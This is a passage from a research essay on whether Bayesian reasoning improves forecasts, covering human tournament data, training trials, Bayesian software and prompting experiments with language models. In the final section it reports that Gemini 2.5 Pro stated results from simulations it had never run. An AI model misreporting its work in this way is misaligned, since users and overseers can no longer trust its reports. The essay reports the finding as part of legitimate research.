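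People who made larger changes to their forecasts had worse Brier scores (a correlation of 0.45), while people who revised more often had better ones (a correlation of 0.32). The average volunteer made two different forecasts per question and changed them by 20 points at a time. In a separate analysis, 175 superforecasters averaged 5.1 different forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time. Among the superforecasters, too, those who made smaller changes were more accurate.

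This fits Tetlock and Gardner's advice to update often and by small amounts, but small updates were mainly a sign that the first forecast was accurate, since someone who starts near the right answer has no reason to move far. Update size was closely related to the accuracy of a person's first forecast on a question and only weakly to the accuracy of the last. Frequent updating, as in the earlier study of 743 volunteers, was associated with more accurate later forecasts but not with more accurate first ones.

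Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been larger or smaller. Shrinking the revisions by up to 30% made the final forecasts as much as 4% worse, while enlarging the revisions by 20 to 30% made the forecasts only 0.3% better. People's revisions were therefore about the right size on average, if slightly too small, and telling everyone to make smaller ones would have made their forecasts worse.

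The value of small steps may also depend on the questions. Nearly three quarters were about whether something would happen by a deadline and ended with no change, which favors people who gradually lower their forecasts. On the remaining questions, the link between small steps and accuracy was only a third as strong and could have been due to chance, although far fewer people had answered enough of them to be included.

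Following Bayes' rule would mean starting from a good estimate and revising it by about the right amount, but people could have done the same by judgment alone.

### What they wrote down

Volunteers could also explain their forecasts in writing, and these explanations might include a likelihood ratio. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues used software to analyse explanations of this kind. Their first study covered 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, and their second used more than 69,000 explanations from GJP.

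One measure was whether the writer used a comparison class, GJP's term for a set of similar past cases. Asked whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer, one forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths when he feels ignored. Another used a comparison class, writing that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which is a start towards a base rate. The researchers trained a program on 200 explanations to detect comparison classes. Explanations that use them tend to contain words like "year", "last" and "average". A separate program scored "dialectical complexity", or how much a writer weighs conflicting points of view.

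In this table, a positive correlation means that people whose explanations had more of the feature were more accurate.

| Feature of the explanation | 2019 tournament | GJP |
|---|---|---|
| Use of comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Number of words | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Talk about the future | −0.09 | −0.21 |

Long explanations tended to score higher on the first two features, but both features predicted accuracy better than length did. The differences between groups were modest. The researchers' model was somewhat better than guessing at telling superforecasters' explanations from those of ordinary trained teams.

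The use of comparison classes supports part of the Bayesian account, because a base rate can serve as a prior. But Karvetski and colleagues analysed only the first explanation each person gave on a question, before there was anything to revise. They did not measure whether people used likelihood ratios or Bayes' rule. Their results show how good forecasters begin, which Atanasov and colleagues also found to be important, but not how they update.

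They also found a reason to distrust self-reports. In GJP's fourth season, forecasters could tick a box to say that they had considered a comparison class. These ticks correlated at only 0.29 with the program's classification of what they had written, which predicted accuracy about twice as well. The program makes mistakes too, and people can consider a comparison class without mentioning it, but a tick is clearly a poor substitute for seeing the reasoning.

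### Testing forecasts against Bayes' rule

A researcher can test whether forecasts are consistent with Bayes' rule without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much a forecast moves with how much uncertainty the movement removes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. The uncertainty of a forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

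Suppose a forecast goes from *p* to *p*′. A little algebra gives

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule can't expect the next forecast to be higher or lower on average, so *p* − *p*′ averages zero, and the right side does too. Movement therefore equals the fall in uncertainty, on average, at every step. Once the question resolves, no uncertainty remains, so the expected total movement equals the uncertainty of the first forecast.

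For a forecast that starts at 30%, the expected total is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecaster never revises it, the only movement comes when the question resolves. The forecast has a 70% chance of falling to zero, which adds 0.3² = 0.09, and a 30% chance of rising to 100%, which adds 0.7² = 0.49. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.21.

The total stays the same if news arrives along the way. Say there is a 40% chance of good news, which should raise the forecast to 60%, and a 60% chance of bad news, which should lower it to 10%. The news adds 0.06 to the expected movement and the resolution adds 0.15. Forecasters who react too much or too little to the same news get different totals:

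| Forecaster | After good news | After bad news | Expected total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 60% | 10% | 0.21 |
| Overreacts | 80% | 5% | 0.305 |
| Underreacts | 45% | 20% | 0.18 |

You can't tell from one question which of these a person is, because even the Bayesian's total will be well above or below 0.21 each time. The averages over many questions should tell them apart.

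Lewis (2023) points out in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a steady decline on one question doesn't break the rule either. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next ten weeks and is equally likely in each of them. If the first week is quiet, the forecast should fall to about 9.1%. There is a 99% chance of this fall and a 1% chance of a jump to 100%, so the average forecast after the first week is still 10%. A forecaster who expects to lower the number almost every week can therefore be rational. We would need to look at many such questions, including those where the event happened, to tell whether the declines were too fast.

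A forecaster can also pass the test without knowing anything. Someone who says 50% on every question until it resolves always has a total movement of 0.25, exactly the required amount. Conversely, a well-calibrated forecaster can fail it. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who reacts correctly to the latest piece of news but forgets all earlier news, so that person's forecasts move far too much.

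### What the test finds in GJP's forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to GJP data from 3,408 people and 291 events. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and 64% of the forecasters moved their forecasts too much. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, those with more excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to have more in the second half (a correlation of 0.71). Careless data entry probably doesn't explain this, because people would have had to miss their true beliefs by about 13 percentage points when those beliefs were near 50%.

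Atanasov and colleagues ran the same test on their 515 volunteers. Forecasters who took larger steps than the median exceeded the Bayesian standard for movement by an average of 0.074 per question. Those who took smaller steps exceeded it by only 0.006, which could have been chance. They were close to the standard partly because the measure sums the squares of the steps, so large steps add the most.

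If people start out too confident, too much movement is compatible with the finding that slightly larger revisions would have helped. Suppose the evidence supports 30%, and someone starts at 5% and later moves to 20%. That is a lot of movement for someone who claimed to be 95% sure, but moving to 30% would have been better. Bayes' rule might have helped this person make the revision, but the original mistake was in the prior.

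Forecasters who followed the rule more closely didn't always score better. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) compared the volunteers' excess movement on one set of questions with their accuracy on another. Excess movement predicted worse scores, with a correlation of 0.30. When the researchers instead measured how far each person was from the Bayesian standard in either direction, the correlation fell to 0.23. If staying close to the standard made people accurate, the second measure should have predicted scores better than the first. Plain step size, which involves no Bayesian standard, predicted scores better than either measure, with a correlation of 0.45.

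### Bayesian without knowing it

A defender of Bayesian reasoning can reply that good forecasters follow Bayes' rule without realizing it. Minto may weigh evidence as it requires, just as a person can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

We need many forecasts to find evidence against this reply, because almost any single series of forecasts is compatible with Bayes' rule given a suitable prior and likelihood ratios. One of Augenblick and Rabin's limits implies that a forecaster who starts at 50% would have to swing between 25% and 75% about eleven times on one question before we could reject the reply with 95% confidence. A forecaster who hardly changes their estimate can never fail this test on one question.

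Over many questions, the reply would be wrong if a person's forecasts consistently moved too much or too little, if we could predict the next change from the last one, or if the person thought an event was as likely to happen within six months as within twelve. It would also be wrong if people reacted much the same to weak and strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found this error in experiments and market prices, with overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones. The two errors have opposite effects on total movement, so a person who made both could appear to follow Bayes' rule.

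By these standards, the reply is false of GJP's typical volunteer, but it may be roughly true of those who took small steps. Neither movement study reports separate results for superforecasters, but their average step of 11 points suggests that they would be among the better performers. Superforecasters also distinguished between time periods better than other people did, though imperfectly. Tetlock's phrase "closer to Bayesians" is a fair description of this evidence.

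Even if superforecasters' forecasts followed Bayes' rule perfectly, this would not support explicit calculation, because they would have reached the right numbers without it and it would have had little to add. Augenblick and Rabin's other data also show that forecasts can come close to the Bayesian standard without explicit use of the rule. The baseball site FanGraphs estimates a team's chance of winning by looking up how often teams in similar situations have won, rather than by multiplying prior odds by a likelihood ratio. Its forecasts moved only 7% less than they should have. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, which come from people trading with one another, moved only about 5% too much. Both were closer to the Bayesian standard than the forecasts of GJP's volunteers, although sporting events may be easier to follow than world politics.

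Kahneman compared forecasting to riding a bicycle, which takes deliberate effort at first and later becomes automatic. After enough practice, a forecaster might think of the base rate as soon as they read a question. Some superforecasters could have learned Bayes' rule, worked through examples and later stopped calculating. Studying the rule would then have contributed to their accuracy. But their later forecasts would look the same if they had learned entirely from practice and feedback, so finding out whether studying the rule helped would require teaching it to some people and not to others.

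## What happened when people were taught or made to use Bayesian methods

GJP trained only some of its volunteers in each of the tournament's four seasons. The course covered much more than Bayes' rule, so comparing trained and untrained volunteers tests Bayesian methods only indirectly. Since the 1960s, other researchers have tested explicit calculation more directly by asking people for likelihood ratios or probabilities and having a computer combine them.

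### A course of less than an hour

GJP randomly assigned new volunteers to take a course or get no training, and kept them in the same group if they returned the next season. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results.

GJP offered two courses in the first season. The probability course taught people to find comparison classes and base rates, use historical trends with caution, average several estimates, look for mathematical models, and watch for common biases. The scenario course taught people to question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases. This second course was much like the training that intelligence agencies already gave their analysts. GJP merged the two courses in the second season, and in the third it added advice on politics, such as learning what the most powerful people want.

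| Season | Course | Trained people | Untrained people | Brier score, trained (0 to 2 scale) | Brier score, untrained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 119 | 152 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenarios | 113 | 152 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 11% |
| 2 | Both combined | 205 | 194 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 12% |
| 3 | Expanded, with politics | 97 | 116 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 6% |
| 4 | Expanded, with politics | 102 | 131 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 7% |

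The trained group did better every season, by more than chance would easily explain. (Chang and colleagues give the improvement as 6 to 11% in their abstract, but their results include 12% for the second season. They also swap the two groups' figures for the fourth season in their text, though the figures are correct in their table.) The gain was about 0.3 to 0.6 of the standard deviation between individual forecasters. That is a lot for an hour's work, though less than the 0.9 or so that people gained from an invitation to an elite team.

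The first season is the most informative because it is the only one that compares two kinds of training. If the benefit came from ideas about probability, the probability course should have beaten the scenario course, and it didn't. With a little over a hundred people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Each course improved accuracy by about 0.12 on standardised scores, and the data are compatible with the probability course being up to 0.05 better than the scenario course or up to 0.07 worse.

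The courses also overlapped, since the scenario course taught people to make the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100% and to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the answer. The untrained group got no training of any kind, so either course might have worked partly by making people take the task more seriously. Another group given an hour's course on something irrelevant would have helped to settle this.

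Some of the benefit of training came from extra effort. In the first and third seasons, trained people made more forecasts per question, and Chang and colleagues' estimates imply that this accounted for roughly a fifth of their advantage. Satopää and colleagues found that training mainly reduced noise, but any routine that people apply to every question might do the same.

Chang and colleagues counted only people who had tried more than 30 questions in a season. If the training discouraged some weak forecasters from continuing, the results would overstate its benefit.

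### Which part of the course went with accuracy

The courses always included some basic advice on updating, which was to revise a forecast by an amount that reflects how strong the new evidence is. Updating became one of the headings that volunteers memorised only in the third season, when GJP adopted the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The "A", which had previously stood for averaging, now stood for "Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate".

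In the fourth season, trained volunteers who explained a forecast could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used. They ticked at least one box on 69% of their 6,714 explanations. The last column of this table comes from the main analysis, in which Chang and colleagues considered all ten boxes together.

| Principle | Explanations | Average score (lower is better) | Link with accuracy |
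|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 | Better |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 | None clear |
| Adjust and update | 1,239 | 0.44 | None |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 | None clear |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 | Worse |
| Select the right questions (later, the right level of effort) | 330 | 0.26 | None clear |
| Know the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 | None clear |
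| Norms and protocols of institutions | 847 | 0.44 | None clear |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 | Worse |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 | None clear |

Using comparison classes was the only principle associated with better accuracy. "Adjust and update", the principle closest to Bayes' rule, showed no sign of a link with accuracy in either direction (*p* = 0.95). Forecasts with the "adjust and update" box ticked averaged 0.44, compared with 0.37 for trained people's forecasts with no box ticked and 0.49 for the untrained group.

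This is some evidence against the idea that Bayesian updating was what helped, but it is much weaker than the evidence from the experiment itself. GJP randomly chose who took the course, but the volunteers chose which principles to use, on which questions, and which boxes to tick. For example, post-mortems are unlikely to make forecasts terrible, but they would be associated with terrible forecasts because people usually review their mistakes after making one.

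The other boxes have the same problem. A forecaster who is asked about a coup in a stable country can easily find a comparison class with a base rate of, say, 2%, and will nearly always get an excellent score. A forecaster following a close election ticks "adjust and update" because there is news every day, and may score badly however well they update. Ticking the comparison-class box would then be associated with better scores than ticking "adjust and update", even if neither principle made any difference. Chang and colleagues standardised scores to allow for the difficulty of questions, which should reduce this problem, but people also tend to update when their earlier forecast was wrong.

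A tick also doesn't mean that anyone calculated, since someone could tick the box after writing down a likelihood ratio or after only a vague feeling that the news was good. Karvetski and colleagues found that ticks in a similar box were a poor guide to what people wrote. Chang and colleagues recommend testing each principle separately, which would mean teaching updating to one randomly chosen group and comparison classes to another.

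### Leaving the multiplication to a computer

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards proposed a way to make people use Bayes' rule whether or not they understood it. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) describes a system in which people judge the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and a computer multiplies the ratios together.

Edwards wanted to correct an error he called conservatism, in which people change their estimates too little in response to evidence. In one of his experiments with Lawrence Phillips, people drew poker chips from a bag that contained either 60% blue chips and 40% red or the reverse. Each blue chip multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly blue by 1.5, and each red chip divides them by 1.5, so once people have drawn 25 more blue chips than red, the probability is over 99.99%. Even with evidence this strong,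 people gave estimates of only 80 to 90%. Edwards thought people could judge single pieces of evidence fairly well but combined them badly.

His largest test, in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966), used an imaginary world of 1975. His team spent about ten hours teaching students its history and politics, then chose the 36 who did best on a difficult exam, and 34 of them finished the experiment. Each student worked through 18 scenarios of 60 reports each from radar, spies and satellites. After each report, they compared peace with each of four particular wars and with "some other major conflict".

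One group judged likelihood ratios for the computer to combine. A second judged the odds directly, and a third judged probabilities. Edwards was trying to imitate how commanders really made such judgments when he had a fourth group say what they would pay for insurance against each war. All the groups started with odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace.

The groups mostly agreed about which way the evidence pointed but differed greatly in how strong they took it to be. When the computer's odds reached 99 to 1 in favour of a war, the people judging odds directly typically reached only 4 to 1, and the insurance group about 2 to 1. Edwards concluded that his system was more than twice as efficient as the next best.

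Edwards used "efficient" to mean that the odds moved further on the same evidence. He had invented the scenarios, so there were no real outcomes to show which odds were right. The computer's odds of 99 to 1 are a probability of 99%, and the people's odds of 4 to 1 are 80%. If war really follows 99% of the time in such situations, the people's expected Brier score is worse than the computer's by (0.99 − 0.80)² = 0.036. If it follows 80% of the time, the computer's score is worse by the same amount. Edwards wrote that without an objective standard he couldn't tell which group was least biased.

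Multiplication also magnifies small errors. If twenty reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, together they multiply the odds by about 7. If someone judges each ratio to be 1.2, the computer will multiply the odds by about 38. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler later found that people overreact to weak evidence, and nearly all of Edwards's reports were weak. GJP's volunteers already moved their forecasts more than Bayes' rule allows, so a system designed to make people move further might have made some of them worse forecasters.

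Some evidence on accuracy comes from simpler tasks, where researchers could calculate the right answer. In a laboratory experiment by Phillips, which Edwards includes in his report, people gave likelihood ratios and a computer combined them. The resulting odds were much closer to the correct odds than those people gave directly, though they were sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough.

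Kaplan and Newman (1963), in *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)*, told 18 psychology students that an enemy was aiming bombs at military, industrial or civilian targets, and showed them where each bomb had landed. In some sessions the students directly judged how probable each kind of target was. In others they judged how probable it was that a bomb would land where it did if the enemy were aiming at each kind of target, and a computer combined these judgments using Bayes' theorem. The computer's probability for the correct target rose higher and faster than the students' own. Making the bombs less accurate worsened the students' direct judgments but not the computer's results.

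However, both methods always gave the correct target the highest probability, so the more confident method was bound to look better. Edwards reports that in a more complicated follow-up by the same researchers and a colleague, the computer's results were slightly worse than direct judgment. The students had apparently used a much simpler model of the task than the researchers intended.

Edwards also found a problem for anyone who does the calculation alone. In a second experiment, eleven of his students judged likelihood ratios, and six of them could also see the computer's running total. Those six students' final odds moved only about two thirds as far, on a logarithmic scale, as those of the other five. Edwards suspected that they were choosing ratios to get the total they wanted. A forecaster with a pencil always sees the total and can adjust the likelihood ratio until the answer feels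 right, in which case the calculation does not improve on intuition.

### The CIA's trials

The CIA tested a similar division of labour on real questions in the 1970s. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, an agency article, explains it with the example of foreign troops arriving at a border. If the analyst thinks such an arrival is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, he gives the machine the ratio 2/1.

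Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* compared this method with conventional analysis on a question from August 1969, whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's nuclear capabilities within a month. Unlike the questions about Edwards's wars, this one had an answer, since the Soviet Union did not attack.

One answer is still far too few to compare two methods. Suppose conventional analysis gave the attack a 10% chance and Bayesian analysis gave it 5%. The Bayesian method would score better, but so would an analyst who had said 0% without reading anything. Even if 5% was exactly right, it would take about 300 such questions for the expected gap between the two methods to be twice the typical effect of luck.

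A larger project ran for three years in a CIA office. Its analysts used Bayesian inference to follow several situations that might have led to fighting, including a possible North Vietnamese offensive in 1974 and a possible war between China and the Soviet Union. These resembled the questions in GJP's tournament and raise the same difficulty, because an analyst who always predicts that war won't break out will usually be right.

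The project also combined Bayesian inference with a version of the Delphi technique, in which group members compare and revise their judgments. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account from inside the project, calls the approach "one very modest method" of adding statistics to traditional analysis, and credits Delphi and Bayesian inference equally for its success. Analysts who thought the project worked therefore could not tell how much of the benefit came from Bayes' rule.

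### Bayesian networks

The BARD software also combines Bayes' rule with Delphi, and researchers have tested it much more thoroughly. Its users draw diagrams of causes and effects, known as Bayesian networks.

*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Desai and colleagues, 2020) illustrates such a network with a delayed journey. There is a 40% chance of heavy traffic, which alone causes a delay 90% of the time, and an 80% chance of rain, which alone causes a delay 60% of the time. Nothing else causes delays. If the two causes act independently, learning that there was a delay raises the probability of traffic from 40% to about 57%. Then learning that it rained lowers that probability to about 52%, because the rain may explain the delay. People often fail to make this second adjustment, which a network makes automatically.

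*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb and colleagues, 2020) reports the large experiment that compared BARD teams with people working alone. Participants worked on three problems over five weeks. One problem required an adjustment like the one for rain, and another involved evidence from sources that tend to make the same mistakes. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for explaining them. The BARD teams got 41% of the points on average and the individuals got 17%.

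The researchers never compared BARD teams with teams that used ordinary software, although they think it "highly unlikely" that such teams would have done better. Cruz and colleagues' experiment helps here because everyone in it worked alone. They recruited 59 people and gave 29 of them a version of BARD without the group features. The other 30 had a blank document and general advice on reasoning with probabilities. Under exam conditions, both groups worked on three problems, two of which Korb and colleagues also used.

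| Comparison | With BARD | Without BARD | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams against individuals, all points | 41% | 17% | 1.7 |
| Individuals against individuals, all points | 48% | 32% | 0.85 |
| Individuals against individuals, only answers to the questions asked | 48% | 20% | 1.6 |

The software therefore helps a great deal even without teammates. However, Cruz and colleagues assigned people by sign-up date, not strictly at random, and allowed BARD users 3.5 hours of training compared with 1.5 hours for the others. BARD also helps people list the possible causes and see how they are connected, which might improve their answers before the computer calculates anything. The study is still good evidence that people solve complicated probability problems better with a Bayesian tool and some training in it than with general advice.

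Korb and colleagues' results suggest that teaching people to calculate by hand is less effective than BARD. After the first problem, they offered the comparison group online lessons in pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, have solved all the remaining problems exactly, but the group still scored far below the BARD teams. Some of its best performers seem to have broken the rules by using their own Bayesian tools. About half the participants in both groups had dropped out by the end, but the researchers found no sign that this explained BARD's advantage, which didn't grow as people left.

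The main limitation for forecasting is that the problems supplied all the necessary probabilities, whereas a forecaster has to estimate them. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which prevents mistakes in arithmetic if people enter the right numbers. Most of the superforecasters who took GJP's urn test got the answer wrong, and this software would probably have helped them. It could not have helped them judge how often coalition governments fall, or how much weight to give a minister's threat to resign.

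IARPA, the agency behind GJP's tournament, also funded BARD and planned a larger, independent test of BARD and three rival systems. So many volunteers dropped out, whichever system they used, that the testers stopped early without usable results. That test would also have used reasoning problems. Korb and colleagues put more realistic problems first on their list for further research, and they want participants to estimate the probabilities themselves.

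## What happened when language models were told to reason as Bayesians

The effect of a method is hard to isolate in people, because someone who learns to use Bayes' rule may also try harder, and nobody can come fresh to the same question twice. With a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a researcher can ask a question, then ask it again in a new conversation with one extra instruction. The model has the same knowledge both times and no memory of its first answer, so a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the instruction.

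### Thirty-eight prompts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, tested the effect of telling language models to reason as Bayesians in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). They used four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 100 ForecastBench questions, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended.

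A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 others added to or changed that request. The Bayesian prompt told the model to start with a prior and, for each new piece of information, to "produce an updated posterior estimate of the outcome". It didn't ask for likelihood ratios, so it falls between explicit Bayesian calculation and Bayesian-style updating. The table shows six of the prompts.

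| Prompt | Instruction | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Give a probability | – | 13.4 points |
| Frequency | Say how many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Base rate first | Start from how often similar events happen, then adjust | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Chain of thought | Explain the reasoning step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 points |
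| Bayesian reasoning | Start with a prior and update it repeatedly | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
| Propose, evaluate, select | Write five answers and pick the best | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

An increase of 0.030 is large for these models. They averaged between 0.208 and 0.227 across all the prompts, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The increase from the Bayesian prompt was therefore nearly as large as their whole advantage over always forecasting 50%.

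With 37 prompts to test, about two would look significant by luck, so Schoenegger and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In their main analysis, only the two harmful prompts in the table still differed significantly from the control. (The published figures seem to apply the correction twice, but the base-rate gains lose significance after one.) The gains from the frequency and base-rate prompts are promising but uncertain, because they stayed significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored the repeated use of the same questions and models.

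The base-rate and Bayesian prompts begin with almost the same request, for a starting probability based on past events, so the Bayesian prompt's harm probably came from the repeated updating that followed. Writing out the reasoning was not harmful in itself, since the chain-of-thought prompt also required it. The models could not search for news, so each "new piece of information" had to come from their own memory. If a model had already used a fact to choose its prior, updating on that fact would count it twice.

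### Bolder forecasts without better information

The Bayesian prompt also moved forecasts furthest from 50%. Whether this was overconfidence depends on whether the forecasts moved in the right direction. For a forecast *p* and an outcome *o* of 0 or 1, the Brier score splits into three parts:

(*p* − *o*)² = 0.25 + (*p* − 0.5)² − 2(*p* − 0.5)(*o* − 0.5).

The second part is a penalty for forecasting anything other than 50%. The third is a reward if the forecast is on the right side of 50%, or a further penalty if it is on the wrong side.

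The averages and standard deviations that Schoenegger and colleagues report imply that the Bayesian prompt raised the penalty for boldness by about 0.027 compared with the control. Raw scores worsened by 0.025, so the offsetting gain from boldness that matched the outcomes hardly changed, which means the extra boldness was almost unrelated to what happened. The chain-of-thought prompt raised the penalty by about 0.017, but its raw scores improved by 0.016, so the gain from its bolder forecasts exceeded the added penalty.

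Counting overlapping evidence twice can make a forecast too bold, as in the earlier example of two newspapers reporting the same threat. Suppose a model gives a merger a 20% chance of closing this year, or odds of 1 to 4, and then reads two articles, each four times as likely to appear if the merger will close this year as if it won't. Multiplying by both ratios gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If both articles paraphrase the same press release, the second adds no evidence, and the right answer is odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. The mistake worsens the expected Brier score by (0.80 − 0.50)² = 0.09. Counting five such articles separately would give 99.6%.

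*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each factor in a forecast. Its derivation requires the factors to be conditionally independent, which means that once you know whether the event will happen, knowing one factor doesn't help you predict another. Two copies of a press release fail this condition completely, and most news about the same event fails it to some degree.

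Double counting can't fully explain the Bayesian prompt's poor results, though. If the models had only given sound evidence too much weight, their forecasts would have moved further in mostly the right directions, gaining more accuracy when they were right as well as losing more when they were wrong. The models probably also gave weight to considerations that had little bearing on the outcomes. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the form of Bayesian updating without being able to do the reasoning.

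### A prompt written by superforecasters

In a second study, the researchers tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two early "reasoning" models, o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. Only one prompt, which superforecasters had written, made a significant difference in the main analysis. It worsened the score by 0.023.

Under this prompt, the model had to give the odds of the event, then write two or three other statements that would make it more or less likely if they were true. It then had to give new odds assuming each statement was true, and finally make a forecast. It did not have to estimate how likely the statements were. Suppose a coalition has a 10% chance of falling, which would rise to 40% if a scandal broke. If the chance of a scandal is only 5%, the scandal scenario contributes just 2 of the 10 percentage points. Imagining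 a scandal is not evidence that one will happen, so it gives the model no reason to raise its forecast.

The result is therefore evidence against half-finished calculations more than against Bayes' rule. It was also less robust than the first study's result, because it was no longer statistically significant after correction in the simpler analysis. The researchers didn't give o1 or o1-mini the original Bayesian prompt, so we don't know whether it would have harmed the performance of models that were better at reasoning.

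### A running probability with notes

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) had more success with a looser kind of updating. At each step of his Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, a language model writes down a probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open, then chooses what to search for next on the web. After at most ten steps, it submits a forecast. The system repeats this process five times and combines the results.

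Murphy tested the system on 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025. It scored 73.3 on ForecastBench's Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Cassi's AI forecaster scored 70.8, and a simple baseline made of market prices and event base rates scored 69.9.

To find out what the written beliefs contributed, Murphy ran the same search process without them. Adding them raised the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, mostly on questions from prediction markets. GPT-5.4's index fell by an estimated 0.4 points, which could have been chance. On market questions, the written beliefs also reduced the typical spread between repeated runs of the Gemini models from about 10 percentage points to 3, while the spread for GPT-5.4 rose slightly. The Gemini models' greater consistency resembles the finding that superforecasters were less noisy than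 other people, but Murphy points out that the written beliefs might instead have led to better searches.

The score also improved as he averaged more runs. As with human crowds, averaging reduces noise whether or not anyone uses Bayes' rule.

Murphy calls the updating "Bayesian-inspired" and warns that it may not meet the consistency conditions for proper Bayesian inference, because the model just produces a new probability at each step. In one of his examples, the model had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, its forecast rose to 65% after it found the executive order that renamed the Gulf. The forecast stayed there for several searches, including one that showed the site used static map images. The model didn't conclude that such images take years to update until it submitted its forecast, which it then cut to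 28%. A strict Bayesian would have lowered the forecast when the evidence arrived. The late correction was still an improvement, since the site didn't make the change in time.

### Explicit calculation against judgment

Murphy also replaced the model's judgment with explicit Bayesian calculation. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical it would be if not. The ratio of the two ratings, slightly adjusted to avoid dividing by zero, served as a substitute for the likelihood ratio, and a program used it to update the odds. Both methods used the same evidence on 80 questions.

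| Method | Brier Index (higher is better) | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability only | 63.1 | 0.136 |
| Best version of explicit calculation | 65.7 | 0.117 |
| Model's own judgment | 70.4 | 0.088 |

This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches among these AI studies. Both improved on the starting probability, but judgment improved on it much more than explicit calculation did.

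The calculation did even that well only after Murphy corrected for overlapping evidence by raising every likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which is called tempering. In the merger example, a power of one half turns the combined ratio of 16 into the correct 4. The best version used a power of 0.35, which shrinks a ratio of 4 to about 1.6. For one version, the best power was zero, which means ignoring the evidence. Murphy chose these powers using the same 80 questions, so any resulting bias favors the explicit method.

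Ratings of how typical a page looks are a crude substitute for likelihoods, and a stronger model might give better ones. The judgment-based system had also chosen the searches, so the evidence may have suited it. But when Murphy asked for likelihood ratios directly, the results were even worse. The ratios were too large and often in the wrong direction.

### Whether newer models can apply the rule

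Language models have become much better at the calculation itself. Imran and colleagues (2025) found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with the theorem, even without extra training to follow instructions.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave newer models a prior and the information needed to calculate the likelihoods, then asked them to identify invented proteins from a series of experiments. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they broke Bayes' rule badly. By the end of the experiments, they gave the correct protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, their answers were almost exact. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported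 results from simulations it had never run. When it could run code, it matched the Bayesian program.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models gave consistent answers to related ForecastBench questions. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, most sets of answers broke a rule of probability. When they asked the questions in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke a rule in only 10% of the 30 sets. A model that reasons coherently within one forecast may therefore still contradict an earlier one.

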